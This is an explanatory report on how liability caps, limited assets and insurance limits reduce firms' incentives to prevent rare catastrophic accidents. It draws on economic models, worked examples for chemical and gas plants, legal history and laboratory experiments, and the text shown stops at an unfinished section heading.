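# How Liability Caps and Insurance Limits Affect Spending on Rare, Severe Failures

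## What liability caps and insurance limits are

A liability cap is a legal maximum on the damages a firm owes for an accident it caused. An insurance limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. When the harm exceeds what the firm and its insurer must pay, the rest of the loss falls on a public fund, taxpayers or the people harmed. Economists have argued since at least the 1980s that a firm that won't bear the full loss will spend too little on preventing very large accidents, though whether firms behave this way is an empirical question.

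### Damages and the reason to take care

Damages are the money a court orders an injurer to pay a victim. A firm that may have to pay them has a reason to spend on safety. If it compares costs, it will keep adding precautions as long as another dollar of precaution reduces expected damages (the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them) by more than a dollar. If damages equal the harm, this level of precaution is also best for society. The economist Steven Shavell (2005) concludes in *Liability for Accidents* that a cap on damages makes the firm's expected payment less than the expected harm, so the firm takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity.

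The effect of a ceiling on what a firm pays also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under negligence, a firm can avoid paying anything by taking the required care, so compliance may still be worth its cost when the ceiling is somewhat below the harm. Under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay, so any ceiling below the harm weakens the incentive to take care. However, a court applying negligence can require only the precautions it can observe.

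Legislatures sometimes grant conditional immunity, which frees a firm from liability for a class of harm if the firm met stated duties. This goes further than a cap, under which the firm still owes damages up to the capped sum.

### Three limits on what a firm can lose

Statutory caps are the most visible limits. *Capping Incentives, Capping Innovation, Courting Disaster* (Popper, 2011) lists several that the U.S. Congress had enacted, including $75 million for an offshore oil spill and $200 million for a rail accident. Many caps have exceptions. The oil spill cap, for example, does not protect a polluter that acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

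The assets that claimants can reach also limit what a firm can lose, even where no statute caps its liability. If a court orders a firm worth $100 million to pay $1 billion, the victims can collect at most $100 million. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. According to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), an injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. A firm's exposure ceiling, the most it can lose to claims, is the lower of its liability cap and its reachable assets.

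Firms can limit the assets available to claimants by placing a hazardous business in a thinly funded subsidiary or selling it to someone with less to lose. The economists Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman looked for such sales among hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four American states. Operators have to seal, or "plug", a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than idle wells that had not. Wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. Small operators can often run ageing wells more cheaply, which probably motivated some of the sales, so the gap may not be due to liability avoidance alone.

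Unlike a liability cap, an insurance limit leaves the firm liable for losses above it, up to the firm's exposure ceiling. The insurer pays for losses below the limit, which creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the potential for moral hazard grows with the size of the policy. Trout says insurers can respond by leaving the firm a share of each loss, charging more for riskier conduct, inspecting firms, or refusing to cover those that ignore a safety standard.

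These measures depend on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device and price the policy accordingly. But it may be unable to judge how well the utility trains its operators, in which case the policy will weaken the motive to train them. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) concludes that laws requiring firms to buy insurance can likewise strengthen or weaken the motive to take precautions. Such laws are nonetheless common, because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. The injurer with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise have borne.

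An insurer can also exclude a type of loss from a policy, which amounts to a limit of zero. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that insurers have begun excluding AI losses. They expect that covering societal-scale AI losses will require new institutions, such as a mutual insurer owned by developers or a government backstop.

### Who pays each layer of a loss

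To see how the limits work together, suppose an accident at a chemical depot would cause $1,000 million of harm. The law makes the depot's owner strictly liable but caps its liability at $300 million. The owner has a policy that pays the first $100 million of claims. A public fund pays up to $300 million of the losses above the cap, and victims bear the rest. The table compares an owner with plentiful assets and an owner with few.

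| Layer of the loss | Owner with $500 million in assets | Owner with $120 million in assets |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | Insurer pays $100 million | Insurer pays $100 million |
| $100 million to $300 million | Owner pays $200 million | Owner pays $120 million, victims bear $80 million |
| $300 million to $600 million | Public fund pays $300 million | Public fund pays $300 million |
| $600 million to $1,000 million | Victims bear $400 million | Victims bear $400 million |

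The richer owner has an exposure ceiling of $300 million, of which its insurer pays the first $100 million. The poorer owner has a ceiling of $120 million, and abolishing the statutory cap would not change what this owner stands to lose.

Now suppose the accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year, and a better cooling system would halve that chance for $3 million a year. This probability-reducing precaution would lower the expected harm by $5 million a year, so an owner who had to pay for all of the harm would buy it. With a ceiling of $300 million and no insurance, the owner would save only $1.5 million a year and would not buy it. Insurance at a fixed premium would reduce the saving further, to $1 million a year.

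The owner has even less reason to build a containment wall, a precaution that limits severity. If the wall would cut the harm from $1,000 million to $600 million, it is worth $4 million a year to everyone together but nothing to the owner, whose bill is the same either way. The insurer gains nothing either, since it pays its full $100 million with or without the wall. The cap makes no difference for an accident that does $50 million of harm, so the weak incentive concerns tail risk, the risk of very unlikely and very harmful events.

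Real arrangements can have more layers than this. By 1978 the United States had capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, which reviewed the scheme that year, private insurers would have paid $140 million of that sum, the operators of the country's 63 private reactors $315 million, and the federal government the last $105 million. The government's share was a form of indemnification, a promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on the firm. The operators' share works out at $5 million per reactor, the same for the reactor that failed as for any other. For losses above $560 million, Congress had promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it thought necessary. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the effect of expecting a government rescue, which gives a firm one more reason to give less weight to a possible disaster.

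### Why legislatures cap liability

The nuclear cap dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and the Supreme Court's account of it includes the three usual justifications for a cap. The first is insurability, since insurers in 1957 were willing to offer only about $60 million of cover, far less than a serious accident might cost. The second is the industry's survival. Company spokesmen told Congress that they would have to withdraw from nuclear power unless it limited their liability, though they also insisted that a major accident was extremely unlikely. The third is that victims received something in exchange for the cap. From 1966 the Act required operators to waive their legal defences after a substantial accident, so victims did not have to prove fault, and it guaranteed a fund to pay them. Without the fund, the Court thought, early claimants might exhaust a utility's assets and leave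 nothing for the rest.

People who lived near two planned reactors had challenged the cap, and a lower court agreed that it tended to "encourage irresponsibility" in matters of safety. The Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that the cap did not loosen the government's licensing process and that a utility that had an accident would itself lose heavily, perhaps to the point of bankruptcy. Both points are fair, but neither fully answers the objection. Licensing is a substitute for the incentive that the cap removes, and it is only as good as the regulator. The prospect of losing a reactor is a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, but that loss is the same however many homes the radiation reaches, so it gives the utility little reason to take precautions that would make a meltdown less severe.

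Insurability came up again after the 2010 blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven workers and did tens of billions of dollars of damage. Liability was capped at $75 million, but BP, the company responsible, waived the cap. Some insurers said they could not cover drilling without a cap. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, left that claim open but described another problem with abolishing the cap. Small drillers would go bankrupt before paying for even a moderate spill, so a higher cap would do little unless the law also made them show that they could pay.

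Popper, whose research received funding from an endowment of the American trial lawyers' association, opposes caps altogether, partly because they fail to keep pace with costs. Congress, for example, left the nuclear cap at $560 million in 1975, although consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1957. Popper also describes the opposing view that the threat of lawsuits hardly affects how companies behave. If that is right, caps do little damage to safety and mainly leave victims short of compensation.

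### Why the effect is hard to measure

A direct test of a cap's effect would compare severe accidents at firms with and without one, but there are too few such accidents. If sixty plants each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year, the chance that all of them would get through a decade without one would be about 55 per cent. If a cap led the owners to cut corners and doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 30 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence about the cap's effect.

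Researchers cannot simply look at what firms spend, because companies seldom publish their safety budgets, and a published total would not separate spending on common mishaps from spending on rare disasters. Governments also tend to cap liability in industries that they license and inspect, so a good safety record may be due to the inspections. And because a cap usually covers a whole industry, researchers often have no similar group of uncapped firms for comparison.

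Researchers work around this by using proxies, such as small accidents, safety violations, firms leaving an industry, and the terms on which insurers offer cover. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses several of these to study a 2001 Texas rule that required oil and gas drillers to carry insurance, which made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often once the rule was in force, while large drillers hardly changed. The small drillers with the worst records left the market. This kind of study is called a natural experiment. It compares firms that were affected by a change in law or circumstance with firms that were not.

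Each proxy can mislead. A firm may leave because it was profitable only while others carried its risks, or because it couldn't handle the paperwork. Premiums reflect only an insurer's guess about the risk of losses below the policy limit. Small accidents need the most caution as a proxy. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had "mistakenly interpreted" falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, as CBS News reported. The US Department of Energy (2007) wrote of a "false sense of confidence" in a safety advisory on the same findings. Hopkins (2009) cites an argument that the mistake is an old one and comes from misreading the Heinrich triangle, a well-known diagram in which many minor accidents sit below each major one. Readers took the minor accidents for early stages of the major ones,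 but the two often have different causes.

A cap makes the problem worse, because the firm remains fully liable for accidents that cost less than the cap. It could therefore have an excellent record on small accidents and still neglect to prevent large ones. Rule violations at firms with very few assets are better evidence, since even a moderate accident would cost more than those firms can pay.

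No single kind of evidence is enough, and this report starts with the kinds that best isolate the effect of a cap. Economic models show what a cost-minimising firm would do. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave that way when the stakes are small and the experimenter controls the rules. Natural experiments provide evidence about real firms, mostly through proxies. The histories of oil, aviation, space launch and nuclear power involve harm on the right scale, but the cap's effect is hard to separate from other influences. AI developers come last. Outsiders can see part of their testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm, to find faults early), but for now the effect of a liability cap on that work must mostly be inferred from the older industries.

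## What economic models predict about precaution under a ceiling

Economists usually study liability ceilings with a model of a single firm that can spend money to make an accident less likely. In this model, the firm spends too little whenever the harm would exceed the ceiling, and the shortfall grows as the ceiling falls. In later work, however, a ceiling distorts some precautions far more than others, and in special cases it can lead a firm to spend too much.

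### The care model

Let x be the firm's yearly spending on care, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident, L the harm the accident would do and K the firm's exposure ceiling. More care lowers p, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Under strict liability the firm pays the harm or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. If it wants to keep its expected costs as low as possible, it chooses x to minimise

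x + p(x) · min(L, K).

Society also bears the harm that the firm doesn't pay for, so it does best when x minimises

x + p(x) · L.

If the liability ceiling K is at least as large as the harm L, minimizing the firm's cost also minimizes social cost, so the firm takes the right amount of care. If K is smaller, the firm spends too little. The term −p′(x) is the fall in the chance of an accident from one more dollar of care. Social cost is lowest where that dollar reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar, which means −p′(x) · L = 1. The firm stops where −p′(x) · K = 1, although another dollar of care would still reduce expected harm by L/K dollars. A firm with a ceiling of $5 billion that could do $10 billion of harm therefore stops when another dollar of care would reduce expected harm by $2.

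Suppose this accident has a 1% chance each year if the firm takes no care, and each $10 million a year spent on care halves the remaining chance. The best amount to spend is about $28 million a year, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 700. With a ceiling of $5 billion, the firm spends about $18 million, and the accident is twice as likely as it would be at the best amount. With a ceiling of $2.5 billion, it spends about $8 million, and the accident is four times as likely. Below a ceiling of about $1.4 billion, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar of care saves it less than a dollar.

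J. S. Summers published an early version of this analysis in 1983, for injurers who are indifferent to risk and cannot buy insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper added insurance and injurers who dislike risk. Shavell proved that under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and that above some level of assets, care rises steadily with wealth.

A ceiling also affects whether the firm runs the activity at all. The firm will operate if its profit exceeds its own expected costs, even when that profit is smaller than the expected harm. More care doesn't fully solve this problem, because some activities are not worth their risks no matter how carefully a firm conducts them.

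### Three precautions at one plant

In practice, a firm chooses among specific measures, many of which it must buy whole or not at all. For example, the owner of a gas-processing plant might be strictly liable up to a ceiling of $500 million. Each year the plant has a 1% chance of an explosion that would do $10 billion of harm and a 20% chance of a leak that would do $20 million. The owner can buy an automatic shutdown system that halves the chance of an explosion, a buffer zone that cuts the harm from an explosion to $2 billion, or extra valve inspections that halve the chance of a leak.

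| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly saving to society | Yearly saving to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system | $10 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Buffer zone | $5 million | $80 million | $0 |
| Valve inspections | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The owner buys only the valve inspections, the measure that benefits society least. It pays for leaks in full, so it has the right incentive to prevent them. An explosion would cost it $500 million, a twentieth of the harm, so it gets only a twentieth of the benefit of making one less likely. The buffer zone, like the containment wall at the chemical depot, saves it nothing.

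The shutdown system would pay for itself once the ceiling reached $2 billion, since half a per cent of $2 billion is $10 million. Raising the ceiling from $500 million to $1.5 billion would triple the most the owner could lose without changing which precautions it buys. In this example, a moderate increase in the ceiling adds no protection against the most serious accident.

### Precautions that limit severity

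The standard model covers only precautions that reduce the chance of an accident. It suits cases such as air crashes, where a careful pilot makes a crash less likely but not less deadly. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) extended the model to precautions that reduce the harm, and to precautions that reduce both the harm and the chance of an accident.

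For measures that only limit severity, they found an all-or-nothing result. If the firm limits the harm enough to bring it below the ceiling, it will have to pay for all of the harm that remains, and so it has reason to choose the right amount of precaution. If it leaves the harm above the ceiling, it will pay the same sum however bad the accident is, and any spending on severity is wasted from its point of view. The firm therefore takes either the best level of precaution or none. It takes the best level only if

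K ≥ h + z/p,

where h is the harm that would remain after the best severity-limiting precautions, z is their yearly cost and p is the chance of an accident.

For the buffer zone, the minimum ceiling is $2 billion plus $500 million ($5 million divided by 1%), or $2.5 billion. The buffer zone does more good than the shutdown system at half the cost, yet the owner will buy it only under a higher ceiling. By the same formula, the problem gets worse as accidents get rarer. If the chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000, the buffer zone would still save society $8 million a year for $5 million, but the owner would not buy it unless the ceiling were at least $7 billion.

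Many precautions reduce both the chance of an accident and the harm it causes. A motorist who slows down, for example, is less likely to hit a pedestrian and will do less damage in a collision. With precautions like these, care rises gradually with the ceiling, as in the standard model, then jumps to the best level once the ceiling is high enough that the firm prefers to remain able to pay.

Some economists have proposed charging firms more than the harm for accidents they can afford, to make up for the large ones they can't. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that such punitive damages can work if the firm controls only the chance of an accident and its ceiling is at least as high as the average harm. If the firm can also limit severity, punitive damages weaken its incentive to do so. Suppose the plant's ceiling were $2.6 billion, just enough to make the buffer zone worthwhile. If a court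 then charged double for an explosion that did $2 billion of harm, the owner would lose the entire $2.6 billion with or without the buffer zone, so it would stop paying for the zone.

### When a ceiling leads to too much care

So far the owner has considered each measure separately. If it can combine them, a ceiling can make it spend too much on preventing an accident and nothing on reducing its harm. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004).

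At the gas plant, the buffer zone reduces the harm from an explosion to $2 billion. With it in place, the shutdown system would save society $10 million a year but also cost $10 million a year, so it is no longer worth adding. The buffer zone alone brings the total cost of explosions and precautions down to $25 million a year. Under a liability ceiling of $2.5 billion, an owner that buys the buffer zone spends $5 million a year and expects to pay $20 million in damages. If it buys the shutdown system instead, it spends $10 million but expects to pay only $12.5 million, so it prefers the shutdown system. It then spends twice as much on safety as it should, and the total cost to society is $60 million a year. The same thing happens at any ceiling between $2 billion and $3 billion.

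Safety spending can therefore be a misleading measure of a cap's effect, because a capped firm may have a large safety budget and still neglect the cheapest way to make a disaster less harmful.

In 1990, T. R. Beard identified another reason a firm might take too much care. A firm near bankruptcy pays for precautions out of the same assets that would go to its victims. If an accident wipes the firm out, the money it spent on care would have been lost anyway, so a dollar of care costs the firm less than a dollar. A firm whose assets are close to the possible harm may therefore spend too much on care, while a firm with very few assets still spends too little.

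This effect is probably unimportant for rare disasters. The discount applies only if an accident happens, so it shrinks as accidents become less likely, as Shavell noted in 2005. If the gas plant's ceiling is its owner's $500 million in assets, buying the $10 million shutdown system leaves $490 million for claimants. That makes the system worth $50,000 a year more to the owner, far too little to change its decision. Under a statutory cap, a firm with ample assets gets no discount, because spending on safety does not lower the cap.

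In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) objected to Beard's result on other grounds. They argued that a firm that might go bankrupt does better to pay spare cash out to shareholders at once than to leave it where claimants can reach it. A dollar spent on care then means a dollar less in dividends, so the discount disappears and the firm takes too little care, as in the standard model. They assume that the firm has no debt and can legally pay out its profits freely. Their objection doesn't apply to the substitution effect, which doesn't depend on the firm holding spare cash.

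### How negligence changes the result

Shavell proved that a ceiling weakens the incentive for precaution less under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes the required care owes no damages under negligence. Suppose the shutdown system costs $4 million a year, and a court would find the owner negligent for not having it. Under strict liability, the system still saves the owner only $2.5 million a year, so the owner doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the owner expects to pay 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, without the system and no damages with it, so the owner buys it. At the original price of $10 million, the owner would not buy it even under negligence. Negligence therefore lowers the ceiling needed for the owner to buy the system, but a ceiling can still be too low to make the purchase worthwhile.

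The result also depends on how courts treat accidents that proper care would not have prevented. Half of all explosions would happen even with the shutdown system, so a careless owner might avoid paying for an explosion by persuading a court that it was one of these. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) shows that if courts always accept this defence, negligence loses its advantage for probability-reducing precautions under a cap. An owner without the shutdown system would then expect to pay only $2.5 million a year, the same amount that installing it would save under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) concludes that strict liability can even produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money.

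For precautions that limit severity, negligence keeps its advantage even if courts accept the defence. An owner without the buffer zone could argue that the explosion would have done $2 billion of harm even with one, but the other $8 billion is still far more than the owner can be made to pay. The table shows the lowest ceiling at which the owner would buy each measure on its own.

| Measure | Strict liability | Negligence | Negligence, with the defence |
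|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system at $4 million | $800 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| Buffer zone at $5 million | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

A negligence rule helps most with the precautions that a liability ceiling discourages most, if courts can observe them. But a firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may continue an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits.

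A gross negligence exception to a statutory cap can have a similar effect. Suppose the plant's owner has $5 billion in assets and a cap of $500 million, and would lose the cap if it operated without a shutdown system. Operating without the system would then cost it an expected $50 million a year, while buying the system for $10 million would bring its total cost to $12.5 million. The exception doesn't encourage precautions that a firm can skip without being grossly negligent, and it has no effect on a firm with only $500 million in assets.

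### Compulsory insurance

If a firm has too few assets to pay for an accident, the law can require it to insure. In Shavell's 2005 model, a firm must show that its assets and insurance together come to a required sum. As with voluntary insurance, the effect on the firm's care depends on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose the gas plant's owner has only $500 million in assets, no statute caps its liability, and the law requires it to show that it can pay $3 billion in damages. It buys about $2.5 billion of cover. If the insurer can check whether the plant has a shutdown system, installing one lowers the premium by about $12.5 million a year and the owner's own expected losses by about $2.5 million. The total saving of $15 million exceeds the $10 million cost, so the owner installs the system, as it would if it had $3 billion of its own to lose. But compulsory insurance restores the incentive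 only up to the required sum. Neither the owner nor the insurer would gain by reducing the harm from $10 billion to $4 billion, because both amounts exceed the $3 billion they would pay between them.

If the insurer can't observe care, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the owner is careful. The owner then has slightly less reason to prevent an explosion than if it had no insurance. An explosion would still bankrupt it, but after paying a premium of about $25 million, it has only about $475 million left to lose. Shavell calls this a premium-related moral hazard. Ordinary moral hazard affects the valve inspections much more. A $20 million leak is well within the policy, so unless the owner has to pay part of each claim, it saves nothing by preventing leaks and stops the inspections. In the extreme case in Shavell's 1986 model, a firm with full cover at a fixed premium takes no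 care.

Even then, compulsory insurance helps by discouraging activities that are not worth their risks, because the premium makes the firm pay for more of the harm it is expected to cause. If the plant made a profit of $20 million a year before accident costs, its owner would run it uninsured, expecting to pay only $5 million a year for explosions and a few million for leaks. The owner would close it if insurance were compulsory and the annual premium were $25 million.

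The law could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This does not weaken the incentive to take care, though it excludes firms that can afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell finds that an insurance requirement is better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe care, and that either may be better if they can't. An insurance requirement can also exclude worthwhile activities if people can't afford the premium, though this is less of a problem for firms that can borrow against future profits.

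Neither policy gives a firm a reason to prevent harm above a statutory cap. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if a statute caps the plant's liability at $500 million, a $3 billion policy would pay out no more than a $500 million one. The records of nuclear and cyber insurance help show whether insurers can observe the precautions that matter and adjust premiums to them.

### An optimal cap for oil tankers

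Most of these models take the cap as given. *On the optimal environmental liability limit for marine oil transport* (Jin and Kite-Powell, 1999) asks what the cap should be for foreign tankers bringing oil to the United States. In its model, the cap is the most that tanker owners pay for spills per ton of oil shipped. A higher cap leaves the American public with less uncompensated damage, but it also makes the American trade less attractive, so owners send fewer tankers and oil becomes more expensive.

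Whether liability should be capped depends on whether tanker owners compete. If they do, unlimited liability is best, because freight rates then include the full expected cost of spills. If they act together as a monopoly, they already hold back ships to keep freight rates high, and more liability makes them hold back more. A cap may then be better. It should be raised until the loss from any further reduction in shipping would equal the public's gain from higher compensation and lower risk.

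For the monopoly case, Jin and Kite-Powell estimated average spill damage at $0.85 per ton shipped and the best cap at $0.38. At that cap, owners would pay an average of $0.24 per ton and the public would bear the other $0.61. When they raised average damage to $2 per ton, the best cap rose to $0.93. They describe these figures as preliminary and meant only to illustrate the model. They also doubt that the monopoly case applies, because a 1990 law had greatly increased tanker owners' liability without noticeably reducing the supply of tankers. This suggests that the owners compete and that unlimited liability is the better policy.

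Jin and Kite-Powell's model is a weak argument for caps because it leaves out how much care tanker owners take. Lowering the cap in the model therefore never makes a given tanker more likely to spill oil. If it did, there would be another reason to set the cap higher. Jin and Kite-Powell left out care to keep the mathematics manageable, and noted that American law already required double hulls, which left owners with fewer safety decisions to make.

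The best cap in the paper's main example was equivalent to about $17,800 per ton spilled. The 1990 law instead set its basic cap according to the size of the ship, though exceptions often removed it. For a large tanker that spilled 300 tons, that cap would equal about $300,000 per ton. For the Exxon Valdez, which spilled about 36,000 tons in Alaska in 1989, it would have equaled less than $3,600 per ton. A fixed sum per ship is therefore more than enough to cover ordinary spills but much too low for the worst ones.

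### What the models leave out

Besides damages, an accident can cost a firm its own property or its customers. The standard model leaves out both losses, and van ’t Veld and colleagues explicitly assume accidents that spare the firm's equipment, such as chemical spills. These losses give a firm more reason to take care. If an explosion would cost the gas plant's owner $1.5 billion in lost property and business, on top of damages capped at $500 million, the shutdown system would pay for itself.

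This works only if the owner has the $1.5 billion to lose. When a firm's ceiling comes from its limited assets, the destroyed plant is one of those assets, and the firm can't lose more than everything it has. The threat of losing its own property should therefore restore more of the incentive to take precautions at a rich firm with a statutory cap than at a poor firm without one. As with a nuclear reactor, this loss gives the owner little reason to limit an accident's severity. Damage to the firm's reputation is more likely to grow with the harm to others, so it gives the owner some reason to limit that harm. Shavell argues that this kind of market pressure works when the victims are the firm's customers, who will pay less for a product they know is dangerous. People who only live near a plant can't apply this pressure.

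Regulation also tends to increase care, because it can require a buffer zone regardless of the owner's ceiling. But as Shavell points out, a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so it has too much incentive to engage in a risky activity.

The care model treats the ceiling as fixed, but firms can lower it by staying small and paying out their profits. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that if large firms have no cost advantage in production or safety, liability gives the smallest firms a competitive advantage, because they can avoid paying for large accidents by going bankrupt. In their model, only these firms eventually remain. Larger firms may survive if they can prevent accidents more cheaply, so the result depends on the industry.

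Finally, managers make these decisions, and they stand to lose different things than the firm does. An accident with a 1% chance each year has about a 95% chance of not happening during a manager's five years in the job. If a safety investment lasts for decades but its cost reduces this year's bonus, the manager has less reason to make it than a long-term shareholder would. Fear of losing their jobs or going to prison gives managers a reason to take more care, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at stake. All of this assumes that managers weigh a 1% chance correctly, which laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt.

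## Laboratory experiments on liability, insolvency and rare losses

In a laboratory, researchers can set the harm, the odds of an accident and the injurer's assets, then observe how much people spend on prevention. Subjects take more care when they are liable, though liability changes their behaviour less than the models predict. In one experiment, subjects with too little money to pay for the harm spent far less on reducing it, but the harm was certain to happen. Experiments on rare losses have produced conflicting results about whether people neglect them.

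### Liability for a rare accident

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) tested liability rules and insolvency together in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*. They recruited 192 students from the University of Jena in Germany, 180 of whom earned a place in the main experiment by doing sums. Each of the 180 started with 40 points, worth about €6.70, and decided in each of five periods whether to pay 1 point for safety. Paying reduced the chance of an accident in that period from 5% to 1%. An accident wiped out the money of another student, who could do nothing to prevent it. All the students made choices as injurers and learned only afterwards whether they were the injurer or the victim. They then repeated the exercise with new partners.

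Each session used one of three rules: no liability, strict liability, or negligence, under which the injurer was liable only if they had not made the safety payment. A liable injurer had to compensate the victim as far as the injurer's money allowed. The victim had 30 points in half of the sessions, so the injurer could always pay in full, and 50 points in the other half, so the injurer could never do so.

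The safety payment cost 1 point and reduced the victim's expected loss by 1.2 or 2 points, so it was always worthwhile for the pair together. Someone who cared only about money would never pay without liability and would always pay under either liability rule. The table shows how often students paid.

| Rule | Predicted | Injurer could pay in full | Injurer could not pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|
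| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

Strict liability raised the overall rate from 50% to 66%, and negligence raised it to 70%. The effect of liability was statistically significant, but at 16 to 20 percentage points it was much smaller than the 100 points the model predicted. The difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance.

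Insolvency made no significant difference either, but this is weak evidence that ceilings are harmless, because the model had predicted no difference. The safety payment was worth making for any injurer with at least 25 points to lose under strict liability, or 20 under negligence, and injurers always had at least 35. Those who could not pay in full had more at stake than those who could, because an accident would take all their remaining points instead of 30.

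A proper test would give injurers fewer than 20 points, so that neither rule should lead them to pay for precaution. Injurers with between 20 and 25 points should pay only under negligence, so including them would test Shavell's result that a ceiling weakens precaution less under negligence.

An older experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), did find a difference between the rules. Its subjects chose how much care to take, not just whether to take it. According to Angelova and colleagues, they steadily met a negligence standard over 35 periods when it was set at or near the best level of care. Under strict liability, they spent too much at first and too little by the end. Following a stated standard may be easier than calculating the best level of care. But the accidents were small compared with the injurer's assets and there was no real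 victim, so the experiment provides no evidence about insolvency.

### Injurers with too little to lose

In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) gave participants assets low enough to change their best choice. In Strasbourg, 240 students played in pairs as firms that jointly caused pollution. The harm was certain and came to 500 points if neither firm invested in reducing it. Each firm could invest any amount from 0 to 23 to reduce the harm, but investing lowered its profit. It then owed half of the remaining harm, up to the value of its assets. In half of the sessions, a firm that could afford it also had to cover whatever its partner couldn't pay.

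Under the rule that each firm owes only its own half, a firm whose partner is too poor to invest makes a profit of 50 points and owes 50 if it invests the best amount for itself, so it keeps its original assets. If it invests nothing, it loses all its assets but keeps a profit of 90 points, which claimants can't reach. Investing is therefore better only if its assets exceed 90 points. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest predicted this all-or-nothing choice for precautions that limit severity.

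The students' choices came close to this prediction. The ranges in the table cover the two ways of sharing liability.

| Firm's assets | Partner's assets | Average investment over 20 periods | Average in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 15.5 to 15.9 | 15.6 to 15.7 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 55 | 120 | 7.8 to 9.0 | 8.7 to 9.1 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0 to 1.6 |

Reducing the richer firm's assets by a third, from 120 to 80, cut its average investment by 78% under one sharing rule and 87% under the other. Average harm was 394 to 423 points when neither firm could pay its share and 62 to 78 points when both could.

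The students learned this gradually. In pairs where neither firm could pay, most groups invested around 8 points on average in the first period, and nearly all investment had stopped by the twentieth. A real firm can't go through 20 disasters to learn the same thing, though it can hire people to do the calculation in advance. The experiment is good evidence that a low ceiling on liability discourages spending to reduce the severity of harm when people understand their incentives. Because the harm was certain, the experiment can't show how people would treat a remote risk.

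*Several liability with sequential care* reports an experiment that combined possible insolvency with precautions that made an accident less likely. Two injurers chose their precautions one after the other and shared liability for any harm. When the second injurer could become insolvent, the first spent more on precautions than the model predicted. But the second also tended to return the first's generosity, which makes the effect of insolvency hard to isolate. None of these experiments combined a single injurer, a rare accident and a ceiling low enough to change the injurer's best choice.

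### Concern for victims

The students in Jena paid for safety half of the time even when an accident would cost them nothing. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the students cared about the victims. Students who described themselves as more selfish paid less often when there was no liability, and liability affected their choices the most.

Other experiments also suggest that liability works partly through people's concern for others. *Law and Norms* found that subjects weighed their own gains against the losses victims would bear after compensation, and gave those losses more weight under a liability rule, even one too weak to deter someone who cared only about money. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found that injurers spent substantially more on prevention when they would owe damages to the victim than when they would owe an equal fine.

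If managers behave similarly, a cap will reduce precaution less than the models predict, because some managers will care about the losses above it. But this effect may be small. When the students in Jena were liable, they did not pay for safety more often if the victim could lose more than they could repay. Acting on concern for the victim also cost them at most about 17 cents per safety payment, whereas a manager deciding whether to spend $10 million on a shutdown system has to justify the cost to shareholders.

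### Insurance against rare losses

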